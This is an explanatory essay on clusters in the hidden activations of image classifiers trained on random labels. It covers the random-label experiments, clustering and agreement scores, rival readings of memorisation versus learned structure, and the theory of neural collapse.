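# Do clusters inside a network trained on random labels show memorisation or learned structure?

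## Training on random labels and grouping hidden activations

A random-label network is a classifier trained on labels assigned at random. The experimenter takes a collection of ordinary photographs, replaces their original labels with randomly drawn ones, and trains the network until it returns the drawn label for all or nearly all of the photographs. Researchers use such networks to study how much a neural network can memorise and how it does so. They can also study the network's hidden activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces for an image. These lists fall into groups, and near the output the groups match the labels, although the labels have nothing to do with the pictures. Whether the groups show memorisation or learned structure depends on how the training works, how researchers find the groups, and what they mean by those two terms.

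### Layers, activations and the training loss

An image classifier is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the result. The most common rule, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer takes the image's pixels, and the last produces one score for each possible label. A final formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

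An image's hidden activations are the numbers that a layer between the input and the output produces for it. A layer with 512 units produces 512 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. A training set of 50,000 images then becomes a separate cloud of 50,000 points in each layer. Two images lie close together when the layer produces similar numbers for them. Early layers are those near the input, and deep layers are those near the output.

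Training means adjusting the weights to lower a number called the loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For one image with training label y it reduces, as Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, write it out, to

loss = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to y. With ten labels and an even guess, p(y) is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. At p(y) = 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent does this for a small batch of images at a time. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

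The formula uses the label only as an index to select one of the probabilities. It has no term for whether the label matches the picture, so the same procedure runs unchanged on random labels.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, borrowed their design from the randomisation tests of statistics. They trained the same architecture twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels in their place. The random labels stayed fixed from epoch to epoch, so a network could fit them by meeting each image many times. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes. The largest used ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies,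 in per cent, with all explicit regularisation (penalties and image distortions meant to discourage overfitting) switched off:

| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
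| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The last column is at chance, which is one in ten for CIFAR-10 and one in a thousand for ImageNet, because random labels follow no rule that could carry over to new images. The surprising results are in the column before it. Zhang and colleagues did not retune anything for the random labels. The loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor. Regularisation did not reliably prevent the fit either. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels, though the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge.

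They also varied the amount of label corruption, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. At every p the CIFAR-10 networks fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily to 90% as p approached 1. So at intermediate values of p, a single network both uses the signal that remains in the labels and fits the wrong ones.

Other variants changed the images themselves. One applied the same pixel permutation to every image, another gave each image its own permutation, and a third replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks could fit these too, and they began to converge sooner on the separately scrambled and pure-noise images than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggested that noise images are easier to label arbitrarily because they already lie far apart, while photographs from one category resemble one another.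 This matters for clustering because a network that fits random labels on photographs has to separate images that look alike.

They proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours (d = 2,352), that is about 102,000 weights. The small Inception network has 1.65 million. The theorem concerns a different architecture, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

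The experiment shows that these networks have enough capacity to fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) infers that the class of functions they can reach is not simple, even in an effective sense, yet they generalise well on natural data. Whether this is peculiar to deep learning is disputed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to much simpler models, including a polynomial, that can also overfit yet do well on structured data. But that dispute concerns networks trained on real labels. Zhang and colleagues examined training curves and accuracies, not hidden activations, so when they wrote that networks fit noise by "brute-force", they were describing an outcome, not a mechanism they had observed.

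Attri and Guth (2026) write in *Memorization in image classification* that success on random labels must rely on memorisation, but that a network need not store each image-label pair independently. Their convolutional networks needed fewer exposures to each CIFAR-10 image to fit it as the training set grew, which would not be expected if each pair were stored independently. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) had reported in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that larger sets of noise take more epochs to fit, so the effect probably depends on the set-up.

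### Finding groups in the activations

The most common way to group activations is k-means clustering:

1. Record the activations of every image at the chosen layer.
2. Choose the number of groups, k, and place k centres among the points, for example on k activations picked at random.
3. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no point changes group.

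No round can increase the total squared distance between points and their centres, so the procedure always stops, though not always at the best solution. It is therefore usually run from several starting positions. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025), which traces an image's route through a network as a sequence of clusters, uses ten restarts. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, prefer agglomerative clustering, which starts with every point on its own, merges groups step by step, and gives the same answer every time. They first rescale each list of activations to unit length, which they found improved the clusters.

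K-means returns k groups whatever the data look like. If asked for ten groups, it will divide even a featureless ball of points into ten. The existence of clusters is therefore not evidence of memorisation or learned structure, but their agreement with a labelling that the algorithm never used can be.

### Scoring the agreement

Purity is the simplest score. It is the share of images whose label is the most frequent one in their cluster.

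The adjusted Rand index works on pairs of images instead. Count the pairs that share both a cluster and a label, and compare that count with what chance would give for clusters and labels of the same sizes:

adjusted Rand index = (shared pairs − expected shared pairs) / (maximum shared pairs − expected shared pairs)

"Maximum" here is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a label. A perfect match scores 1, a random one scores about 0, and one worse than random scores below 0.

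In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten true classes, and each image gets one of ten labels at random, with 100 images per label. K-means finds ten clusters of 100 images in an early layer, and again in a deep layer. Within each layer, all ten clusters have the same proportions, but the most common label or class is different in each.

| Layer (invented data) | Compared with | Make-up of each cluster | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
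|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Assigned label | 15, 13, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 | 15% | 0.00 |
| Early | True class | 37 of one class, 7 of each other | 37% | 0.08 |
| Deep | Assigned label | 91 of one label, 1 of each other | 91% | 0.81 |
| Deep | True class | 15, 13, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 | 15% | 0.00 |

Counting pairs of images confirms the 0.81. A cluster of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, so ten clusters contain 49,500. At most, all of these pairs could share a label, and about 4,905 would by chance. The 91 matching images in each deep cluster form 4,095 pairs, or 40,950 over all ten, so the score is (40,950 − 4,905) / (49,500 − 4,905) = 0.81.

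The rows at chance have a purity of 15% rather than 10% because purity counts only the most common label in each cluster. If a cluster of 100 images has nothing to do with the labels, each of the ten labels appears ten times on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the largest of the ten counts is usually near 15. This chance baseline falls as clusters grow, from 100% for single-image clusters to about 27% for clusters of ten and under 11% for clusters of 5,000. A purity of 27% could therefore be chance or a clear effect, and a reader needs the cluster sizes to tell which.

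We therefore need a score that subtracts chance agreement. The plain Rand index, the share of all pairs on which clusters and labels agree, is unsuitable because most pairs of images differ in both cluster and label, so even the chance rows score 0.82. Nguyen and Kornblith split their data into as many as ten times more clusters than there are subclasses, and they report purity together with adjusted mutual information, another chance-corrected measure.

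The early layer's score against true class is low because images that look alike can belong to different classes, not because of noise. A bird and an aeroplane against the same blue sky, for example, may look more alike than two birds do. The deep layer's score of zero follows from the experiment's design. The labels were assigned at random, so a cluster of images that share an assigned label contains a random mix of true classes. The score would be near zero even if the cats within each cluster were still grouped together, so it does not show that the layer has lost class information.

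High agreement between clusters and class labels can also mislead. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to tell cats from dogs on images where, 90% of the time, cats had a red patch and dogs had a blue one. The purity of their cluster sequences, measured against the class labels, was 0.96. Randomising the patch colours reduced purity to 0.54 and accuracy from 96.5% to 54%, which shows that the clusters had been following patch colour.

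### Why the two-dimensional picture is not enough

Many papers plot activations with t-SNE or UMAP, which map high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close. The plots tend to show well-separated clusters, but in a t-SNE plot these are weak evidence that the activations themselves are well separated. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any clustered dataset, there is another dataset with arbitrarily weak separation and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

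Adding one constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the t-SNE result unchanged, and a large enough constant makes all points nearly equidistant. The order of each point's neighbours stays the same, so the plot may correctly show which points are closest and still be useless for judging how strongly the groups separate. t-SNE can also hide real clusters. In one case, adding a single point at the mean of the data made two real clusters disappear from the plot.

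de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, review t-SNE, UMAP and their relatives and are on the whole in favour of using them, as a source of hypotheses. They advise against running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional coordinates, and warn that the gaps between islands do not reflect distances in the original space. For a random-label network this means clustering and scoring the full activations, with the plot as an illustration at most.

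### Senses of "memorisation" and "learned structure"

People use "memorisation" to mean several things, and they can easily switch between meanings when arguing about clusters. Arpit and colleagues define it as whatever networks do when trained on noise. By that definition, any network trained on random labels memorises, so nothing found in its clusters could be evidence for or against memorisation.

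*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines memorisation for a single example. The memorisation score is the probability that a network gives the example's label after training on the full set, minus the same probability after training without that example. The label counts as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. In a random-label network with ten labels, every image scores about 0.9, because the network is nearly certain of the label when the image is in the training set and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it otherwise. The score depends only on outputs, so it would be 0.9 both for a lookup table and for a network that fits its labels through elaborate features shared among thousands of images.

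Memorisation can also mean failure on new inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) records the term "extreme memorization" for perfect training accuracy with chance test accuracy, which is exactly the random-label case. This meaning agrees with Feldman's measure when averaged over a dataset, because he showed that the mean score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The two can differ for individual examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports that networks memorise some training images that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. When Becker and colleagues penalised networks for carrying image-specific information, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. Storing a fact as a single item is hardly a defect, and a model probably has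 to do so for the capital of France, an example from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026).

Used without a qualifier, memorisation will mean giving the right output for training examples by means that do not carry over to new ones.

"Learned structure" is also ambiguous. Some structure is in the inputs before any training, since photographs have edges and textures and some of them look alike. Even a layer with random, untrained weights maps near-identical pictures to nearby points, so clusters based on appearance in an early layer may not result from learning. An ordinary classifier is meant to find structure in the relation between inputs and labels, but full randomisation removes that structure. The remaining kind is structure in the weights, meaning regularities of the images that the network learned in training without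 help from the labels.

Arpit and colleagues trained networks for one epoch from 100 different starting points and recorded how often they misclassified each example. For noise images, the error rates varied between examples as much as chance would produce. They varied more for real images with random labels, which suggests that the networks used some patterns the images share. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can speed up later training on another task, but can harm it under other conditions.

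*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the information a model holds about a particular dataset from the information it holds about the process that generated the data. When labels are assigned at random, knowing this does not help to predict any of them, but the images are still photographs. Learned structure, meaning regularities that the network acquired in training and that also hold for unseen inputs, can therefore only be structure of the images.

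### The pattern to explain

In a network trained on random labels, activations in the early layers cluster by how the images look, while those in the deepest layers cluster by assigned label, even if the images have nothing else in common. Finding where this change happens requires measuring each layer. In neural collapse, an extreme state reached late in training, the last-layer activations for each label shrink to a point.

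The pattern fits a common view of deep networks, in which early layers generalise and later ones specialise. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, infers from several studies of this kind that networks memorise their training examples in the last few layers, but it also cites newer work in which layers throughout the network contribute. Orderly clusters can form in the deep layers even when the labels mark no real categories. In a classifier trained on true labels, ten tight groups with a purity of 91% would look like proof that the network had learned ten categories, but a network trained on random labels can produce groups just as tight and pure.

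## Three readings of the clusters

Researchers largely agree on the pattern but disagree on what it shows. On the memorisation reading, the deep clusters record stored labels. On the learned-structure reading, the network has also learned real regularities in the images and builds the label clusters on top of them. On the controls reading, researchers can't settle the question without comparing one network's clusters with those of other networks. Few researchers have defended any of these readings as a position about clusters, so parts of each argument come from results published for other purposes.

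Papers that support different readings describe the pattern similarly. The main source for the memorisation reading, *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021), reports that the last layers group images by random label while the early layers still group them by true class. The main source for the learned-structure reading, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, concludes that early layers generalise and later layers specialise, whether the labels are random or real.

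The two works use different set-ups, though. Stephenson and colleagues tested several levels of label corruption, but their main results come from networks trained with half the labels randomised. In such a network, the early layers can learn about the true classes from the remaining correct labels. That signal is missing when all the labels are random, so the early grouping there needs another explanation.

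### The memorisation reading

1. The experimenter drew the labels independently of the images, so nothing in an image helps to predict its label.
2. A layer's activations depend only on the image and the network's weights.
3. In the deep layers, the clusters match the assigned labels far better than chance, although the clustering algorithm never received the labels.
4. The match cannot come from the images, so it must come from the weights, which can only have acquired it from the training labels.

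The deep clusters are therefore a record of stored assignments.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* states the first premise as "there is nothing to learn". Stephenson and colleagues point out that this holds only if random labels are sometimes allowed to be correct. If the experimenter redraws every correct label, a picture of a cat never has the label "cat". With ten classes, a network that recognised cats could then guess the label one time in nine instead of one in ten. The gain is small, but it means that memorisation is no longer the only way to beat chance.

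The step to the fourth premise is persuasive, and Becker and colleagues give it some experimental support. When they attached an extra output layer to a network with frozen, untrained weights, the layer could not fit random labels, so the information it needed was not readily available before training.

The conclusion is less secure if "a record of stored assignments" means "nothing but stored assignments". The premises establish where the match with the labels comes from, but not what else the activations contain or how the network stores the labels. Stephenson and colleagues do not hold this stronger view, since they describe the early layers' features as "still fairly general" after memorisation.

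Stephenson and colleagues state that memorisation happens mostly in the deeper layers. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) had already located it in the final three convolutional layers of the networks it examined. Stephenson and colleagues measured how easily flat boundaries separate groups of activations, and the 2018 paper measured how well activations survive compression. Neither ran k-means, so applying their results to clusters is an inference. It is a small step from the results of Stephenson and colleagues, because they write that the network "has learned to group these examples by their random labels".

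### The learned-structure reading

1. Randomising the labels leaves the regularities of the images intact.
2. Training on random labels fits the early layers' weights to these regularities, which also hold for images outside the training set.
3. The deep layers receive only what the earlier layers pass on, so the network has to build its label clusters out of those features.

"Memorisation" is then a correct description of the network's outputs but not of everything inside it.

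Someone who holds this view can accept every premise of the memorisation argument but applies the word "memorisation" to less of the network. They don't apply it to features that carry over to new images, even when the network uses those features to memorise.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* supports it directly by proving, under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, that the first layer's weights align with the main directions in which the images vary. The paper does not discuss label clusters, so the claim that the network builds them on top of these aligned features is an inference.

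The third premise is almost self-evident for layered networks, but the kind of features the deep layers receive matters. Becker and colleagues could read random labels accurately only from later layers, and concluded that abstract features can still be specific to individual images. Their network was learning to classify ImageNet at the same time, so this is a similar case rather than a direct test.

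Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, consider two similar hypotheses. Training on corrupted labels might irretrievably reorganise every layer around those labels, or some layers might keep information about the true classes that the output does not use. They argue for the second, but their evidence is weaker for fully random labels, where their probes recovered the true classes only when built from the true labels. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that training put it there, since it was already in the photographs. They claim that networks *retain* this information, so citing them as evidence of *learned* structure requires a further inference.

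### The controls reading

1. Tight groups that match the labels appear in the deep layers whether the labels are true or random.
2. Groups that follow appearance can turn up even in layers that nobody has trained.
3. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis.

Tidy clusters in a single network therefore settle little, and the informative quantity is the difference between that network and a suitable control.

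The third premise is the likelihood ratio of ordinary statistics:

strength of evidence = P(observation | hypothesis A) / P(observation | hypothesis B)

Suppose tight, pure groups appear in 98 of 100 networks trained on true labels and in 95 of 100 trained on random ones (these numbers are invented). Such groups are then only about 1.03 times as likely with true labels as with random ones (0.98 / 0.95), so finding them is almost no evidence about whether the labels marked real categories.

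The best source for the first premise is *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), which reports neural collapse in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The paper uses this result to justify a mathematical simplification.

The warning comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. It is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should test their explanations against explicit null models, and it lists several mistakes they can make without them. One is to measure one quantity and make a claim about another, for instance by showing that a concept can be read from the activations and concluding that the network computes it. Researchers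 could easily make the same mistake with the purity of deep clusters.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) test an interpretability method by running it on language models with randomised weights. Adebayo and colleagues used the same check on image classifiers in 2018. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposes fitting a simple classifier to a network's features with the real labels, fitting it again many times with shuffled labels, and comparing the results. None of these works is about clusters in random-label networks, so the controls reading is an application of their general position.

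Which control is suitable depends on the claim:

| Control network | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, untrained | Whether the early grouping existed before training |
| Same images, a new draw of random labels | Whether the deep groups move with the labels |
| Same images, true labels | Whether meaningful categories make any difference to the groups |

Claims about a random-label network need their own controls. This is easy to forget because such a network is a natural control for claims about ordinary classifiers.

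The demand for controls is easier to meet for the match between deep clusters and random labels, because a researcher can shuffle the labels again and score the same clusters against the new list. Appearance clusters in the early layers have no such built-in control. The controls reading is a claim about evidence rather than networks, so once the comparisons have been made, a person can hold it together with either of the other readings.

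### Points in dispute

The readings differ on five points. The first is whether label clusters follow from the training objective alone. A network can fit the labels without forming tight groups, as long as flat boundaries can separate its last-layer activations by label, so something else has to explain the tight groups. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) leaves the images out of its model and treats each training example's activations as numbers that the optimiser can set freely. Tight label groups still emerge. If real networks behave like this, the deep clusters add little information beyond the training accuracy. But *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and Lienen, 2022) reports evidence that memorising noisy labels loosens the groups, and its model includes the network's limited capacity to account for this. The objective probably explains why label clusters form,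 but explains less about how tight they are.

Researchers also differ on where in the network the change from grouping by appearance to grouping by label happens. Stephenson and colleagues found an abrupt change in the final layers, although earlier work had led them to expect a gradual one. A late, sharp change is consistent with the memorisation reading, because it gives the stored labels a definite place, and with the learned-structure reading, because it leaves most of the network free for general features. Both readings would be harder to defend if the network stored labels a little at a time across many layers. Measurements of activations alone cannot rule this out, because weights outside the layer where labels become readable may also have helped to store them.

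The readings differ most directly on whether the early grouping is learned or was already present before training. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, found that their probes could beat chance on the true classes before the network had any training. Appearance clusters in an early layer are therefore evidence of learned structure only if they go beyond the clustering in the same layer before training. The alignment result in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* does concern an effect of training, but the effect is on the weights, which can change while the grouping stays much the same.

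Researchers also disagree about whether true classes survive in the deep layers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, whom Ketha and Ramaswamy quote, chose not to probe networks fitted to random labels because the measurements would be "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy probed them anyway and recovered true classes in most cases. Stephenson and colleagues, however, found that the late layers mix the true classes together again as memorisation proceeds. Complete neural collapse would settle the question for the training images, because images given the same random label would have identical activations and no probe could tell them apart. Real networks only approach this state, so the small differences that remain within a cluster might still indicate the true class.

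The last question is whether the clusters yield a shared rule for labelling new images. Accuracy can't test this, because no label for a new image is correct, but agreement between networks can. If the structure of the images determined a new image's label, networks trained on the same random labels from different starting weights should give it the same one. Attri and Guth found that such networks disagree on new images, and disagree more as each becomes more confident. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, likewise conclude that networks have one way to learn and many ways to memorise. These findings support the memorisation reading for the deep layers. They are much weaker evidence about the early layers, because two networks could share the same general features and still attach labels to them differently.

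## Why the last layers group examples by any labels they are given

The last step in a classifier, from the final hidden layer to the scores, is linear, so a network that fits its labels must separate examples with different labels in that layer. Separation alone doesn't produce clusters, which form as training continues. The simplest mathematical model of how they form leaves out the images, so random labels should produce the same clusters as true ones.

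### Separation without clusters

For an image with last-layer activations h, the network computes one score per label:

score for label k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is a list of weights, b_k is a single number, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The network returns the label with the highest score. Any two labels have equal scores along a flat surface, so in a network with 100% training accuracy, flat boundaries separate the training activations by label.

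Points can be separable without forming clusters. Suppose the points with label A lie along one side of a long straight road and those with label B along the other. The road separates them perfectly, but k-means with two clusters would divide the points halfway along the road, and each cluster would contain both labels in equal numbers.

A layer can even separate labels that it was never trained on. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, if N points in d dimensions have no special alignment, flat boundaries through the origin can produce every two-way labelling when N is at most d, and exactly half of them when N is 2d. When d is large and N is well above 2d, they can produce almost none. With 50,000 images and 512 units, there are about 98 images per dimension, so an untrained layer of that size has essentially no chance of separating random labels. This probably explains why Becker and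 colleagues could not fit random labels from frozen, untrained weights.

Much wider layers can make inputs linearly separable without any training. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves that a sufficiently wide random layer does this for two sets of inputs with high probability. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) shows that, for N training inputs with no two parallel, a random ReLU layer makes all N activations linearly independent if its width is of the order of N log N, multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. For 50,000 images, N log N is about 540,000. The output layer can then produce any scores for the training images, including 1 for the assigned label and 0 for the others.

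A very wide layer with random weights can separate the images by any labelling, so reading random labels from it proves little. This is one reason for testing probes on control tasks. However, the layer's activations can't cluster by every labelling. Its clusters depend only on the images and the random weights, so they match a random labelling no better than chance, and clustering by label requires training.

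### How training tightens the groups

Cross-entropy falls fastest when an image's activations move in this direction:

(1 − p(y)) w_y − (sum over the other labels k of p(k) w_k)

The first term pulls the activations towards the weights of the assigned label y, and the second pushes them away from the weights of the other labels. Every image labelled y is pulled towards the same w_y, whatever it shows. Gradient descent adjusts weights rather than activations, so the activations can move in this direction only as far as the earlier layers allow. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) similarly splits the gradient for the output weights into a pull towards activations with the matching label and a push away from the rest.

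The pull continues after the network gets every training image right, because the factor 1 − p(y) never reaches zero. It is 0.1 when the network gives the label a probability of 90%, and 0.01 at 99%.

A shared pull doesn't guarantee that the activations will meet at one point, so the usual explanation adds a penalty on size. In practice this is weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the squared weights to the loss, but simplified models often penalise the squared activations directly. If we replace all the activations for label y with their mean, the average loss can't rise, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the activations. The penalty on squared activations falls unless the activations were already identical. For example, the points (1, 3) and (3, 1) each have a squared length of 10, but their mean, (2, 2), has a squared length of 8. Any spread within a label therefore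 raises the penalty without lowering the loss, so at the optimum all activations with the same label are identical.

*Neural Collapse* gives this argument for squared-error loss. The same argument works for cross-entropy because it relies only on convexity. The penalty seems to matter in real networks too, since Hong and Ling cite earlier work in which networks trained without one fitted their data but did not collapse.

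### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image classifier on seven standard datasets with true labels. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and found four regularities in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

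1. The activations for each label shrink towards their mean.
2. The label means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible.
3. The output weights for each label line up with that label's mean.
4. The network gives each image the label whose mean is nearest.

The arrangement of the means is called a simplex. Its angles follow from a short calculation. Take K centred means, scale them to length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two. The centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

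0 = K + K(K − 1)c, which gives c = −1/(K − 1)

| Number of labels, K | Cosine between centred means | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° |

No arrangement can push all the means further apart, because a lower cosine would make the squared length negative.

When checking this in a real network, the measured cosines depend on whether the overall mean has been subtracted from each label's mean. ReLU activations are never negative, and Hong and Ling prove that in a model with this restriction, the uncentred means are at right angles to each other. Without the subtraction, the cosine in a fully collapsed ten-label network would therefore be 0 rather than −0.111.

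If collapse were complete, the ten correct clusters would have no spread, so the best k-means solution would recover the labels exactly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.

### A model without images

The standard explanation of neural collapse is the free-activation model, in which the optimiser can set each training image's last-layer activations to any values. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* uses a version that is close to ordinary training. The optimiser chooses the output weights W, the activations H and the score offsets b to minimise

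average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)|W|² + (λ_H/2)|H|² + (λ_b/2)|b|²

where each λ sets the strength of a penalty. The cross-entropy depends on the scores and labels, and the scores depend only on W, H and b. There are no pixels anywhere in the formula. If two images swap labels, the optimiser can swap their activations and leave every term unchanged. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same for any two assignments with equal numbers of each label, and so is the best arrangement of points. The only difference is which image goes where.

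The paper proves that this best arrangement is the simplex, provided that the layer has at least K units and each label has the same number of images. If the layer has more than K units, there are also no false minima where the optimiser could get stuck. Random labels come close to this balance. Drawing one of ten labels at random for each of 50,000 images gives each label about 5,000 images, with a standard deviation of 67. Shuffling the original CIFAR-10 labels keeps the numbers exactly equal.

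In real networks trained on true labels, the paper found collapse with three different optimisers, although test accuracy differed notably between them. This suggests that collapse depends more on the loss and the size of the network than on the choice of optimiser.

The model assumes that the earlier layers can send any image to any point. Hong and Ling object that this makes it nearly a pure study of optimisation that leaves out how well the labels fit the data. Their own analysis includes the data. With a single hidden ReLU layer, collapse requires that each label have a weighted sum of the pixels that equals 1 for every image with that label and is zero or less for all others. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per label but only 3,072 pixel values per image, so barring a coincidence no such sum exists. This is true for any layer width and for both true and random labels.

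When the inputs have more dimensions, true labels can make collapse easier if the inputs already form tight groups that match them. A second hidden layer removes this advantage in principle, because with a wide enough first layer, a collapsed optimum exists for any labelling of a dataset without parallel inputs.

That result describes the optimum but doesn't show that training reaches it. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, study a three-layer network whose first layer is infinitely wide. They prove that the spread among examples with the same label is small wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, and that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches such points. This bound doesn't require the labels to be related to the inputs. Their other main result, that the test loss can vanish at the same time, assumes well-separated data.

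### Collapse in networks trained on random labels

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* found collapse with fully random labels, as the model predicts, in both a four-layer fully connected network and ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. Wider versions of each network collapsed further and made fewer training errors, and the sufficiently wide ones made none.

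Width probably matters partly because wider networks can fit more of the labels. A narrow network that still gets some of its training labels wrong can't have gathered all the images with each label at one point. The experiment therefore shows that collapse with random labels needs enough capacity to fit them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width beyond that.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, so only part of the labelling was arbitrary. The activations first formed ten groups that followed the true classes. After the network had fitted all the training labels, the activations collapsed into 20 groups, one for each new label. Nothing in the images distinguishes the two halves of a class, so the final split can only have come from the labels. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues also found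 that fine structure remains inside collapsed clusters.

Real networks rarely collapse completely. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) compared the margins of networks trained on natural and randomised labels. An image's margin is how far the score of its training label exceeds the next-highest score. Full collapse would give every training image the same margin. After 200 epochs the margins were far from equal, and they were smaller with random labels.

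The data affect the degree of collapse even when the labels are true. *Neural Collapse* compares two of the networks that Papyan and colleagues trained, using a measure of the spread within labels relative to the spread between them. This measure was about 0.01 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 for the much larger ResNet152 on ImageNet. The free-activation model predicts zero for both, because it describes the state that training moves towards and not how close a particular network gets by the end of training. Clusters for random labels may therefore be looser than clusters for true labels after the same amount of training, even if the same process produces both.

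The same forces may act on more than one layer. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports a preliminary experiment on a network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits with true labels. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest. The layer before it collapsed later and less completely, and the first layer collapsed least. The paper suggests that once the last layer has settled, it may cause the layer before it to collapse, but one small experiment can't establish that.

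### Whether new images collapse too

So far, collapse has meant collapse of the training images, but Hui and colleagues also define two versions for new images. In weak test collapse, each new image lands on one of the K points, and in strong test collapse it lands on the correct one. The strong version is unrealistic because their definition requires collapse for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify every new image as well as possible.

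They trained several standard networks on five datasets with true labels. The spread of the training activations became very small in many but not all cases, while the spread of the test activations never became negligible. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images made the test activations tighter but the training activations looser. They conclude that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation, and point out that a network can collapse perfectly on its training set and still behave as a random function on new images.

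Yang and colleagues report that *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) found that collapse extends to test images and even to new classes. That paper measures the spread of two classes relative to the distance between them. Hui and colleagues reply that its results don't meet their definition, which requires the spread to vanish as training continues on a training set of fixed size. Much of the disagreement is about whether a smaller spread is enough to count as collapse.

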